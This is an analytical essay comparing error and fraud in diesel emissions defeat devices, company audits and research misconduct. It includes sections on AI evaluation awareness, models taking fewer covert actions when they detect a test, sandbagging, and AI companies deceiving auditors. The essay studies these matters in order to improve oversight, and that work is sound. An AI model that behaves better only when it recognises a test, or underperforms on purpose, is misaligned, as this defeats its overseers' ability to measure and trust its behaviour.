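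The software in that ruling detected the test in order to obtain approval. Later cases show that such a purpose is enough to make software a prohibited defeat device, but isn't necessary. *GSMB Invest* concerned the update that Volkswagen installed to repair its cars after the scandal. With the update, exhaust recirculation worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. The dealer argued that every maker of diesels in that emissions class used such a "temperature window", and that the German regulator had accepted it. The court still found that the update was a prohibited defeat device, as Agence Europe reported in *'Dieselgate', Court of Justice of EU rules Volkswagen's software update illegal*. The window responded to the weather and the altitude, and nobody had to prove that it could recognise a test. In November 2022 the court applied the same reasoning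 to software that weakened emission controls at normal temperatures for most of the year, according to its press release *Approved environmental associations must be able to bring legal proceedings* (2022).

US regulators don't have to prove a motive either. When the EPA investigates a design, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires the manufacturer to show that the design does not "unnecessarily reduce" emission control in normal driving. The code's *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2013) also allows the EPA to test any vehicle in normal driving conditions. Road measurements reveal excess emissions, and inspecting the software then shows whether a design feature causes them.

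### Where the courts still needed intent

Proving that a car contains a defeat device does not prove that a particular person committed fraud. According to the EPA, Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. The criminal counts included conspiracy and obstruction of justice, which depend on what people knew and meant to do. An English judgment (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2020) records that the company also admitted in the US that its cars could not have passed the tests without the device.

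Prosecutors of individuals also had to show who knew what the software was for, which exhaust measurements could not have shown. US courts sentenced two Volkswagen employees to prison in 2017. In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison.

Buyers who want compensation may not need to prove intent. Paragraph 826 of the German Civil Code requires intentional harm, but paragraph 823(2) requires only ordinary negligence, as the law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2023) notes in its account of a claim against Mercedes-Benz. This matters for temperature windows because a manufacturer that relied on a regulator's approval may have been careless without meaning to cheat.

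Recent litigation has turned to how much manufacturers owe. In *CM and DS v Volkswagen AG* (2025), two buyers sought damages for cars with a temperature window. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 1 August 2025 that national courts may limit the compensation, as long as it adequately covers the buyer's loss (Agence Europe, *Court of Justice of European Union interprets right to compensation*).

### AI models that recognise a test

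AI developers also test a product in one setting and rely on the results in another. Before release, they give a model tasks, including some designed to elicit misbehaviour, and use the results to decide how widely to release it. The results may be misleading if the model has evaluation awareness, meaning it can detect that it is being tested.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent in an experimental training run. They also found evidence that this awareness changed models' behaviour, as models were less likely to take covert actions, such as withholding information, when their reasoning treated the situation as a test.

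A model that recognises tests can look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 2 per cent of the tests, the developers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 4.9 per cent. If it recognises 20.6 per cent, they will measure about 4 per cent, and at 90 per cent only 0.5 per cent, although the model's behaviour in use is the same. Developers who compare two versions of a model therefore need to know whether the later one misbehaves less or recognises more tests.

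A rate of evaluation awareness is hard to interpret by itself. Researchers often measure it by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or suspect a test when there is none. If a model mentions being tested in 20 per cent of tests and 19 per cent of real conversations, it can hardly tell them apart. If it does so in 20 per cent of tests and 0.01 per cent of real conversations, the remark is strong evidence of a test. Volkswagen's software had to recognise the test without mistaking ordinary driving for it.

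### Different behaviour without an aim to deceive

A model can behave differently under test without trying to deceive anyone. Its answer depends on its whole input, so it may answer a question more carefully when the question reads like an exam than when it appears in a casual message. Training can strengthen this difference, because a model rewarded for caution mainly on tasks that look like tests may learn to be cautious mainly on those tasks. Similarly, training against a check that misses some errors selects errors that nobody wanted. The temperature window resembles this more closely than Volkswagen's original software does, because it made the cars cleaner in some conditions than in others without having to recognise a test.

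A model can also behave worse in a test than in real use. If it takes an implausible scenario for fiction, it may play along and do something it would not do if the consequences looked real, so misbehaviour in such a test may be a false alarm. With the Volkswagens, regulators could assume that emissions would be higher on the road than in the laboratory. AI developers can't always tell whether a test overstates or understates misbehaviour, so adding a safety margin may not be enough.

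A ban modelled on the EU definition would be difficult to apply to a language model. Car inspectors can look for software that senses speed or temperature and adjusts a valve. In a language model, nearly every part responds to the input and affects the output, so there may be no separate device to find. Developers can still measure whether a model behaves differently when tested by giving it the same task with and without signs of a test and comparing the results. A consistent difference is a reason to distrust the test, whatever the cause.

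The reason a model behaves differently when tested affects how long a repair will last. If the model is reacting to a few artificial details, developers can replace them with realistic ones, and the difference should shrink. If it is trying to pass, it may respond to any remaining signs of a test, so developers will need to check each new test. Researchers have methods for looking for such an aim, but a developer who can test the model under the conditions in which it is used needs them less.

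### Realistic tests and monitoring in use

The nearest equivalent of a road test is to draw the tasks from real use, with the same tools, instructions and kinds of user. This works well for common tasks, but a random sample will usually miss rare ones. Developers can write extra tests for dangerous situations, but they cannot give a model a real opportunity to cause a disaster, so the tests that matter most will probably remain somewhat artificial.

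Monitoring the model in use avoids the problem of unrepresentative tests, because the developer checks the outputs that people rely on. If the monitoring covers every use, there is no unmonitored use in which the model could behave worse. If it covers only a sample, the developer should draw the sample at random, as election auditors do. Either way, nobody needs to know whether the model would have recognised a test.

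But monitoring depends on measuring the harm. An instrument can measure NOx to a small fraction of a gram, whereas the person or model that judges an AI system's answers may miss the same errors every time. Monitoring also happens after an output is released, unless the developer holds back each output until it passes. The affected Volkswagens went back to the 2009 model year, six years before the first notice of violation. The EPA began approving modifications to the cars in 2017, but the modifications could not remove the NOx already in the air. A delay may be tolerable in the low-stakes conditions that Christiano describes. When the stakes are higher, the developer needs a check that stops a harmful action before it happens, or has to rely on tests that the model may recognise. If the developer relies on such tests, it matters whether the model is trying to pass them.

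## Company accounts: one threshold for error and fraud, two ways of looking

Once a year, an outside firm of auditors examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. The auditors must obtain reasonable assurance, meaning a high level of confidence but not certainty, that the accounts are free of material misstatement "whether due to fraud or error". The same threshold therefore applies to a clerk's mistake and a director's lie. But auditors have to search for the two in different ways, because people who commit fraud try to hide it, and company managers, like carmakers, know roughly which tests to expect.

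### When a misstatement is material

A misstatement is material if it could change the decisions of people who use the accounts, such as investors and lenders. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, treat a matter as material if a reasonable person would be substantially likely to consider it important (*Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99*, 1999).

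Suppose the company that miscounted its spare parts makes a profit of $10 million a year and lists 512 parts it doesn't have. If each part costs $40, the company overstates its stock by about $20,000, and its profit by the same amount, because it treats the missing parts as unsold instead of used up. That is 0.2 per cent of the profit and will probably not affect anyone's decisions. If each part costs $2,000, the error is just over $1 million, or about a tenth of the profit, and the auditors cannot give the accounts a clean opinion until the company corrects it. In both cases, the auditors don't need to know whether a failing chip, a careless analyst or a saboteur produced the number.

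Some companies and auditors assume that a misstatement of less than 5 per cent is immaterial. The SEC's staff accept this as a first step but not as a substitute for looking at the circumstances. For example, a small error can matter if it turns a loss into a profit. Errors that cancel can matter too. If a company overstates both its sales and its costs by $2 million, its profit is correct, but investors will think the business is larger than it is. An auditor who looked only at the profit would miss both errors, just as the fixed list (1, 1) in Freivalds' check missed two errors that cancelled.

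### Why fraud is harder to find than error

Auditors in more than 130 jurisdictions use standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its new standard on fraud, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), defines fraud as an intentional act "involving the use of deception to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage". Managers, board members, employees and outsiders can all commit it. They may falsify the accounts, or steal from the company and falsify records to hide the theft. An analyst who knowingly skips a reconciliation to meet a deadline acts deliberately, but this isn't fraud if no deception is involved.

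The IAASB warns that procedures that work for error may not work for fraud, mainly because people who commit fraud try to conceal it. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, covers 2,402 cases of fraud by people against their own organisations. Only 11 per cent involved no concealment. In 39 per cent, the culprits created false paper documents, and in 9 per cent they made false journal entries directly in the company's ledger.

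Collusion can make false evidence look independent. An auditor who asks the warehouse manager to confirm the accountant's stock figure seems to have two sources, but has only one if the manager and the accountant have agreed on a story. ACFE found a median loss of $324,000 when three or more people took part in a fraud, compared with $55,000 for one person. Larger schemes may need more people, so collusion may not explain the whole difference.

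Senior managers can also override the controls that would stop anyone else. A company may require two signatures on a payment, but a finance director can tell a subordinate to sign. In the ACFE cases, frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months before anyone detected them, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees.

### A sample of invoices and one journal entry

Suppose the spare-parts company issued 10,000 sales invoices last year, worth $40 million, and clerks made mistakes on 3 per cent of them. An auditor picks 100 invoices at random and compares them with the customers' orders and the delivery notes. The auditor can expect to find about three mistakes, and has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. This works well for finding clerical errors, because they are spread throughout the invoices and comparing the documents reveals them.

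On 31 December, the finance director uses a single journal entry to add $2 million to both sales and the money customers owe. No invoice supports the entry, so the auditor could check all 10,000 invoices and still miss it.

The auditor could find the entry by adding up the invoices and comparing the total with the $42 million in the ledger. A director who expects this will also forge an invoice for $2 million. The random sample then has a 1 per cent chance of including it. If the auditor instead picks invoices in proportion to their value, 100 picks will include the forged one more than 99 per cent of the time. But it will match a forged order and delivery note, so the auditor may examine the invoice and still accept it. Asking the customer would expose the forgery, unless the customer is part of the fraud.

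A risk-limiting election audit avoids this problem because auditors sample paper ballots that the scanner cannot alter, but the finance director can alter the records that a company's auditor samples. An independent record helps the auditor detect such changes, while a larger sample doesn't help much. The IAASB gives the example of an auditor who wrote to a bank about a subsidiary's account and learned that the account did not exist.

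### What the standard requires

Because managers can override controls in unpredictable ways, the IAASB requires auditors to treat override as a fraud risk at every company, however honest its managers seem. In every audit, they must test journal entries, including some from the end of the reporting period, when false entries are common. They must also obtain evidence that their list of entries is complete, because a manager could leave a false entry off the list and testing the rest would not reveal it. This work is still necessary when software posts the entries. Automation may reduce accidental errors, but a manager may still be able to change the amounts posted.

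Auditors must review estimates for bias and ask whether unusual transactions have a real business purpose. They start by presuming that a company might falsify its revenue, and they must investigate when people give inconsistent answers. The audit team must also discuss how managers could commit and hide fraud.

Auditors must also make some of their work unpredictable. They might visit a warehouse without notice, change how they choose samples, or test items too small to be material. Unlike the random list in Freivalds' check, this comes with no worst-case guarantee, and nobody can calculate the chance that a surprise visit will expose a forged invoice.

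The IAASB published the revision in July 2025. It applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so a company whose financial year starts in January will first come under it for 2027. A fact sheet, the IAASB's *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements*, attributes the revision partly to public scrutiny after several large corporate failures. The main changes are:

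- Auditors must find out how the company's whistleblower programme works, if it has one.
- They must design their tests without favouring evidence that supports the managers' claims.
- Before finishing, they must step back and ask whether they have enough evidence about the risks of fraud.
- If they suspect fraud, they must learn enough about it to judge its effect on the audit. They can stop there only if it is clearly inconsequential.
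- For listed companies, the published audit report must identify the fraud-related matters that were most significant in the audit.

The revision also clarifies that the difficulty of finding fraud does not excuse weak evidence. But auditors still don't have to use procedures designed specifically to detect forged documents. They have to investigate if something makes them doubt a document, such as an invoice number out of sequence or a file last edited after its supposed completion date. This leaves a considerable gap, because forged documents are common in the ACFE cases and a careful forger will avoid such signs. Closing it would mean authenticating documents at every company, even though most of the documents are genuine.

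### Small misstatements made on purpose

Managers who know the percentage threshold can predict which errors the check will catch. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* quotes Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, complaining that companies deliberately recorded errors below a percentage ceiling and then dismissed them as immaterial. Suppose a company earns $10 million in each of three years but reports $9.6 million, $10 million and $10.4 million. Each figure is within 5 per cent of the truth, yet earnings appear to grow by about 4 per cent a year.

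The SEC's staff responded with their 1999 bulletin, which explains how they apply the law but isn't a formal rule. They wrote that management's intent "does not render a misstatement material", though it may be significant evidence of materiality. Managers who falsify profits presumably think the difference will matter to investors, and they are in a good position to judge that.

On this argument, a small deliberate misstatement is still material because of its amount, and intent only helps the auditor to notice that the amount matters. The staff say a small error may be material if, for example, it hides a missed profit forecast or lets the company meet the conditions of a loan. An error that did either could be material even if a clerk had made it by accident.

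A deliberate misstatement also casts doubt on everything else that the managers have told the auditor, and correcting the number does not remove that doubt. Suppose the finance director charges a $3,000 family holiday to the company as business travel, and a clerk separately records a $3,000 repair in the wrong account. After the company corrects both, the auditor can stop considering the repair but still has reason to doubt what the finance director has said. The IAASB requires auditors who find a misstatement due to fraud to reconsider their existing evidence, including management's statements. It ordinarily considers fraud by senior management to be material, however small the amount, and warns that fraud is unlikely to be an isolated occurrence.

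The holiday therefore matters because of what the fraud implies about other statements. Both reasons apply to the three years of managed profits. The amounts create a false trend, and investors also learn that management may have moved any profit figure a few per cent above or below the truth. An auditor who could check every figure against an independent record would need to consider only the amounts. In practice, auditors take some of management's answers on trust, so they have to judge the managers as well as the figures.

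US law also treats the two $3,000 errors differently. Publicly traded companies must keep reasonably accurate books, and the SEC's staff consider how a misstatement arose when they judge whether the books are accurate enough. A company need not always correct an insignificant clerical error, even after the auditor finds it, but a deliberate misstatement of the same size may be illegal. If it is illegal and not clearly inconsequential, the auditor must make sure the board's audit committee knows about it.

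### Judging intent in an estimate

These rules depend on telling a deliberate misstatement from an accidental one, which the SEC's staff acknowledge is often difficult. The IAASB makes the same point about estimates. Suppose customers owe the company $10 million at the end of the year, and the finance director estimates that they will never pay 2 per cent of it. They end up not paying 4 per cent, so the accounts overstated profit by $200,000. The director may have lied, been too optimistic or been unlucky.

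Auditors therefore have to compare earlier estimates with what happened later. If honest estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low, five in a row that flatter the profit will occur by chance once in 32 times. Such a run is evidence of bias but not of intent, because an honest optimist would produce the same one. It is more suspicious if the estimates move with the profit target, so that the director expects few bad debts in years when the company would otherwise miss its forecast, and many in good years. This suggests that the errors were selected to meet the target, since a different target would have produced different errors. Even this pattern does not prove fraud, because a director under pressure may sincerely interpret the evidence favourably.

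The IAASB suggests that auditors who suspect deliberate bias may bring in forensic specialists, who interview staff and read internal messages. But auditors can often tell that the accounts are wrong without knowing the motive. If the evidence supports losses of between 3 and 5 per cent, an estimate of 2 per cent is wrong whatever the reason for it. The judgment is harder when a company makes ten estimates, each just inside the end of the reasonable range that raises profit. No single estimate is clearly wrong, but together they may overstate profit by a material amount. Auditors who see signs of bias therefore have to reconsider the estimates as a whole.

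Auditors do not make legal determinations of fraud. The IAASB explains that fraud is a broad legal concept, while the auditor is concerned with material misstatements of the accounts. Auditors also lack a court's power to compel witnesses, and the suspect has had no trial. But auditors must act on suspected fraud, which includes allegations. They ask managers about it, normally at least one level above the people who seem to be involved, and go to the board if the suspects are managers. If they can't establish whether fraud has made the accounts materially wrong, they have to consider what that means for their audit opinion. In exceptional cases, they may resign.

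These steps do less harm to an innocent person than a dismissal or a conviction, so they can reasonably require less evidence. A body that must make a formal finding about someone, such as a university investigating research misconduct, needs a standard of proof.

### How often external audits uncover fraud

External auditors were the first to detect only about 2 per cent of the frauds in the ACFE study. Tips exposed 43 per cent, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Internal auditors detected 15 per cent, and about 4 per cent were discovered by accident.

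External auditors made 2 per cent of the discoveries, but this does not mean that they miss 98 per cent of frauds. The data exclude frauds that nobody discovered, because ACFE asked fraud examiners about cases they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. A colleague may also report a fraud before the annual audit can find it, since half of the cases lasted a year or less.

Most of the cases were also not the kind that external auditors mainly look for. Ninety per cent involved the theft or misuse of assets, with a median loss of $100,000, which would be immaterial at a large company. The frauds that external auditors did find tended to be larger. ACFE reports a median loss of $334,000 for these 37 cases, compared with $138,000 for those that began with a tip.

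Falsified accounts are a fairer test of external audits, but only 6 per cent of the cases involved them. These frauds had a median loss of $1 million and lasted a median of 24 months. A fraud of that length spans two year-ends, so where the company had annual audits, auditors probably approved false accounts at least once. These figures don't measure how many people audits deter from committing fraud. The evidence supports the new requirement to look at whistleblower programmes, because an employee who saw a finance director forge an invoice is a better source than a sample of invoices.

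### Assurance levels for AI companies

Companies that develop AI also make claims that outsiders cannot easily check, such as that they have tested a model for dangerous abilities. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors with access to confidential information should verify these claims. They borrow the distinction between error and fraud from accounting and define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The first two can reveal mistakes but are less likely to reveal deliberate deception. The upper two are meant to deal with deception as well. The access at each level determines what the auditor still has to take on trust:

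| Level | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, weeks to a few months | Several versions of one AI system, from the outside, and a few internal documents | The company's written statements, including those about how it trained the system |
| AAL-2, at least several months | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs, records of computing use, and staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the records genuine and complete |
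| AAL-3, several years | The full inner workings of all models, detailed logs, and anything else that causes concern | That the company has not organised a deception elaborate enough to survive this scrutiny |
| AAL-4, continuous | All of the company's systems, computing hardware and decision-making | The auditors' own methods and staff, but not the company's honesty |

At AAL-1, a company could have the auditor test a well-behaved version of a model while customers use a different one. At AAL-2, the auditor checks whether the statistical signatures of the two versions match. The auditor also repeats some of the company's tests to see whether it ran them as described, and looks for sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test.

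An audit of a company's best-known product may miss a riskier model that only its staff use, much as a sample of invoices misses a journal entry. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company. They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they judged AAL-1 already achievable, but AAL-3 and AAL-4 neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet.

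At AAL-4, the auditor should be able to rule out "materially significant deception", so materiality still sets the threshold. An auditor can look for such deception by accounting for the company's computing hardware. Suppose the records show what 80 per cent of its chips were doing last month. The rest may have been running a model hidden from the auditor, or the company may keep poor records. Brundage and colleagues mention both possibilities. The auditor does not have to decide between them if it withholds approval until the company has accounted for the other 20 per cent with evidence that the company could not have falsified.

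## Published research: correcting the record and finding misconduct

Auditors can withhold approval of a company's accounts until they have the evidence they need. People usually find problems in a scientific paper after it has been published, when other researchers may already be relying on it. The journal can then decide whether to correct or retract the paper, and the author's university can decide whether anyone committed misconduct.

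### An impossible average

Suppose a psychology paper reports that 20 people rated their mood in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and that the average was 3.47. The 20 answers must add up to a whole number, so their average must be a multiple of 0.05. It could be 3.45 or 3.50, but not 3.47.

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes a check that a reader can apply without seeing the data. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means".

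The check shows that something in the paper is wrong, but not why. The author may have typed 3.47 instead of 3.45. One person may have skipped the question, which would make the average right and the number of people wrong, since 19 answers that add up to 66 average 3.47. Or the author may have made the average up.

An author who invents an average at random has a one in five chance of picking a possible one, because 20 of the 100 two-digit endings are multiples of 0.05. But an author who invents 20 individual answers and averages them will pass every time. GRIM is predictable, like the fixed list in Freivalds' check, so it catches typing errors and clumsy fabrication better than careful fabrication.

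The GRIM test can also raise false alarms. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a preprint, explains that the observations have to be whole numbers and that the reader must know the sample size. If the 20 people each answered three questions and the paper averages all 60 answers, 3.47 is possible, because 208 divided by 60 rounds to it. Rounding can also cause false alarms, because eight answers that add up to 25 average 3.125, which some software rounds to 3.13 and some to 3.12. With 100 or more answers, every average with two decimal places is possible, so the test can't detect an error.

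In the published version of *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers examined 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals and could apply the test to 71. About half of these (36) contained at least one apparently impossible average, and 16 contained several. Brown and Heathers asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received it for nine. All nine had at least one reporting problem, and several needed extensive corrections. These results are good evidence that reporting errors are common, but they do not measure fraud. The authors who sent no data may have lost the files, promised their participants confidentiality or had something to hide.

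### When a journal retracts

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, treats retraction as a way to warn readers that they cannot rely on a paper's findings. Its *Retraction guidelines* (2025) list honest error, naive mistakes and misconduct as possible causes of unreliable data, and state that the purpose of retraction is "not to punish the authors". If the impossible average is a typing slip that doesn't affect the conclusions, the journal can publish a correction. If the main finding doesn't hold with the correct figure, the journal should retract the paper, whether the author was careless or dishonest.

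However, intent still matters somewhat. According to the summary in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, the guidelines reserve corrections for small errors that do not affect the conclusions and are not associated with misconduct. A small deliberate error may therefore need more than a correction, much as a small deliberate misstatement can matter in company accounts.

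Editors can also act on evidence about a whole group of papers. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE's retraction guidelines cover batches of articles affected by the same manipulation. Retracting a batch is quicker than investigating each author, but it may also affect authors who had no part in the fraud. COPE now recommends that editors offer such authors a fresh review before publishing the retraction notices.

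### How many retractions are due to misconduct

Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012), in *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications*, reviewed 2,047 retracted papers in biomedicine and the life sciences. They attributed 67.4 per cent of the retractions to misconduct and 21.3 per cent to error. Fraud or suspected fraud accounted for 43.4 per cent of all retractions. The rest of the misconduct was plagiarism or duplicate publication, which do not necessarily make the data wrong. Freijedo-Farinas and colleagues (2024) also attributed about two-thirds of retractions of European biomedical papers to misconduct.

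These shares depend on what researchers can learn about each retraction. Suppose 60 of 100 retracted papers were fraudulent and 40 contained honest errors. If a third of the notices for fraudulent papers mention only "errors in the data", a researcher who relies on the notices will count 40 frauds and 60 errors. Fang and colleagues also consulted other sources, such as investigation reports and news coverage, and concluded that uninformative notices had led earlier studies to underestimate fraud. Leaving out notices that give no reason might not solve the problem, because editors may be vaguest when they suspect fraud but can't prove it.

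Even if every retraction notice were accurate, the shares would not show how often wrong papers are fraudulent. Many honest errors lead to a correction instead of a retraction, and many more probably go unnoticed. One fraudster can also account for dozens of retractions.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) asks journals to explain why they are retracting an article. An editor can give much of this explanation without judging the author. For example, the editor can write that twenty whole-number answers cannot average 3.47, and that nobody has established the cause of the error.

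### What a misconduct finding requires

US universities that receive money from the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, must follow a federal rule on research misconduct, 42 CFR Part 93. The Department of Health and Human Services revised the rule in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024). The revision took effect on 1 January 2025, and universities must apply it to allegations they receive on or after 1 January 2026. Earlier allegations stay under the 2005 version unless the university and the accused researcher both choose the new one in writing.

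The rule defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error and differences of opinion. Fabrication means making up data or results. Falsification includes changing or omitting data so that the research record is inaccurate. To make a finding, the university must show three things:

1. The researcher departed significantly from the accepted practices of the research community.
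2. The researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
3. The evidence makes the allegation more likely true than not, a standard that lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence.

The university has the burden of proof. A committee that is 60 per cent sure has met the standard, although it should expect to be wrong in about four of ten such cases. The Office of Research Integrity, the HHS office that oversees these cases, adds in its *Honest Error Guidance* (2025) that a university need not disprove honest error if there is no evidence of it. If there is, the university must consider that evidence, whoever provides it.

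The same paper can therefore be wrong enough to retract without anyone committing misconduct. In the table, the average of 3.47 is assumed to come from a study of 20 people and, except where noted in the first row, to affect the paper's conclusions.

| What happened | Journal | Misconduct committee |
|---|---|---|
| The author mistyped 3.45, and the conclusions still hold | Corrects the paper | Finds honest error |
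| A bug in the author's software changed the result | Retracts the paper | Finds honest error |
| A supervisor knew that the data might be false and published anyway without caring | Retracts the paper | May find recklessness |
| The author made up the result | Retracts the paper | Finds fabrication |

The journal does not have to wait for the committee. HHS allows universities to alert editors to potentially inaccurate data during a case, and its confidentiality rules do not stop a university from acknowledging that published data may be unreliable.

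### Recklessness

HHS defines acting intentionally as acting "with the aim of carrying out the act", and acting knowingly as acting with awareness of the act. Neither definition mentions a wish to deceive. Both are closer to what Avižienis and colleagues call intent than to what they call objective. A researcher who changes ten answers to win a promotion and one who changes them because they are confident the theory is true both act intentionally. The committee has to show that the researcher changed the answers deliberately and was not correcting a mistake, but it doesn't have to show what the researcher hoped to gain.

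To find recklessness, a committee doesn't have to prove that anyone set out to falsify anything. A researcher is reckless if they show "indifference to a known risk" of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Suppose a statistician warns the head of a laboratory by email that a student's data contain 12 identical rows, and the head publishes the results without asking the student about the rows. If the student invented them, the email is evidence that the head knew of a risk, and the failure to ask is evidence of indifference.

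Without the email, the head may only have been careless. The Office of Research Integrity's *State of Mind Guidance* (2026) explains that a departure from accepted practice is not enough to establish recklessness. Failing to take enough care is not enough either, unless the researcher knew of a risk in those particular circumstances. An investigator who alleges recklessness therefore does not have to prove a purpose but must still prove what the researcher knew, which can be just as hard when the only evidence is the researcher's own account.

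*Defining "recklessness" in research misconduct proceedings* (2023) reports that universities struggle to tell reckless conduct from negligent conduct, especially when the accused is the senior author and someone else did the primary research. Findings against such authors may be harder to make under HHS's revised definition of recklessness, which requires indifference to a known risk, than under its first draft. The draft defined recklessness as acting "without proper caution despite a known risk", according to Foley & Lardner's *Research Misconduct*. A supervisor who worried about the 12 identical rows but accepted a feeble explanation might have met the draft definition, but was not indifferent.

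### The Gino case

The dispute between Harvard and Francesca Gino, a former professor at its business school, shows that settling what someone did, and in what state of mind, can take much longer than correcting the papers. Three academics who write Data Colada, a blog that examines research data, raised concerns about four of her papers. Gino denies the allegations. In one study's spreadsheet, which was otherwise sorted by experimental group and participant number, they found rows out of order, and those rows strongly supported the hypothesis. An accidental rearrangement could explain the order, but it would be an odd coincidence if it moved mainly rows that supported the hypothesis.

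Data Colada approached Harvard in July 2021, according to *Harvard Business School Will Make Its Investigation Report on Francesca Gino Public* (Poets&Quants, 2024). Harvard's own documents, collected with *Final Report of Investigation Committee Concerning Allegations against Professor Francesca Gino* (Amabile, Kaplan and Cole, 2023), describe the next steps. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) reports the later ones.

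| Time since the first complaint | Step | Evidence or issue |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Harvard notifies Gino of a preliminary inquiry | Data Colada's allegations |
| 9 months | Two professors complete the inquiry | Discrepancies in the data, Gino's written response and an interview with her |
| 20 months | A committee of three finds misconduct on all five allegations, one of them not unanimously | Research records and interviews with Gino and several witnesses |
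| 3 years 10 months | Harvard revokes her tenure | Whether there was "grave misconduct" |
| 5 years 4 months | A judge rules for Harvard on all eight of Gino's claims | Whether Harvard acted lawfully |

The two professors raised one false alarm during the inquiry. They thought the number of participants in a data file did not match the published paper, but Gino pointed out that they had looked at a different study in the same paper, and they withdrew the point. They concluded that nothing she had told them could explain the other discrepancies.

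The discrepancies alone could not show who had altered the data. According to The Harvard Crimson, one of Gino's main defences was that somebody else could have done it, and she suggested a co-author, who denied it. The investigation committee concluded that Gino had committed misconduct "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly". That summary does not specify which of the three applied.

A later dispute produced unusually detailed forensic evidence about a person's actions. In October 2023, Gino announced that she had found a data file that matched the published results, and said Harvard should have used it. Harvard claims that she fabricated it. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) describes a report by an expert whom Harvard hired. Simonsohn is not a neutral source, because he is one of the three Data Colada academics, whom Gino sued along with Harvard.

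Harvard had copied her work laptop in autumn 2021 and again in 2024. The expert found the file only in the later copy. The earlier copy had a file with the same name in the same folder, but with different contents. According to Excel's own record, someone last saved the new file on 23 September 2023, but the laptop's file catalogue gave the date as 17 July 2010. Saving a file updates both dates and copying it updates only the catalogue date, so the catalogue date should never be older. The expert concluded that someone had changed the catalogue date by hand. The laptop's log also showed that someone plugged in a USB drive on 23 September 2023 and copied the file from it 18 seconds later.

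The copy from 2021 is an independent record, because nobody using the laptop in 2023 could alter it. It is strong evidence that the file arrived after the investigation, but it doesn't establish who changed the date or why. Even if Harvard proves its claim about this file, that would be only indirect evidence of who altered the original data years earlier.

On 2 November 2026, the judge found that Harvard's decision to impose sanctions had a substantial basis in the evidence available at the time, but he stressed that he had not decided whether Gino committed misconduct. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, report that she has asked him to reconsider one claim. Her lawyers argue that his approach undermines Harvard's own requirement of "clear and convincing evidence", which is stricter than the preponderance standard the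 committee used. She also maintains that one finding relied on a timeline of computer files that both sides' forensic experts dispute. Harvard's defamation counterclaim against her, which concerns the disputed data file, is still pending.

Journals had retracted all four papers by March 2024. Readers therefore had their warning more than two and a half years before the ruling.

### Checking the author's other papers

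A retraction that doesn't establish the cause of the errors corrects one paper but may leave the author's other papers unexamined. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* advises editors not to assume that earlier work by the author of a fraudulent paper is valid. Editors can ask the author's university to vouch for the earlier work, or they can retract it or publish an expression of concern. But this advice applies only once a paper is known to be fraudulent. If a journal retracts a paper for "unreliable data" and nobody asks why the data were unreliable, dozens of other papers by an author who fabricated data may stay in circulation. The committee that found misconduct by Francesca Gino also recommended an audit of her other published empirical studies, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Business School Investigation Report Recommended Firing Francesca Gino*.

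This is a good reason to check the other papers, but not to wait for a finding of intent, because an honest error can spread just as widely. If a laboratory's software records every skipped question as a zero, every paper that used the software may be wrong. To choose which papers to check, an auditor needs to know what each one shares with the retracted paper, such as a program, a data file or the person who handled the data. Some of Gino's co-authors took this approach in 2023, when they set up the Many Co-Authors Project to record who had collected the data for the papers they had written with her.

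Auditors can limit their work by checking a random sample of papers. Suppose an author has written 100 papers and ten contain false data. An auditor who checks 20 papers at random has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten, whether the false data came from a bug or from the author. This assumes the auditor will recognise false data when checking a paper, which can depend on the cause. Rerunning the analysis on the author's data file can reveal a bug, but not that the author changed the file first. An auditor who compares that file with the original responses held by a survey company can detect either problem. Where no such record survives, the auditor has to judge the author as well as the data, just as company auditors have to judge the managers.

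A misconduct case also gives a university a reason to secure evidence quickly. Harvard could compare the two versions of the disputed file only because it had copied the laptop in 2021. An auditor who asks a dishonest author for data may give that author time to prepare a false file. Journals could reduce this risk by requiring authors to deposit their raw data before publication. This would make later changes detectable but would not expose data fabricated before the deposit, so a copy sent directly by the survey company would be better.

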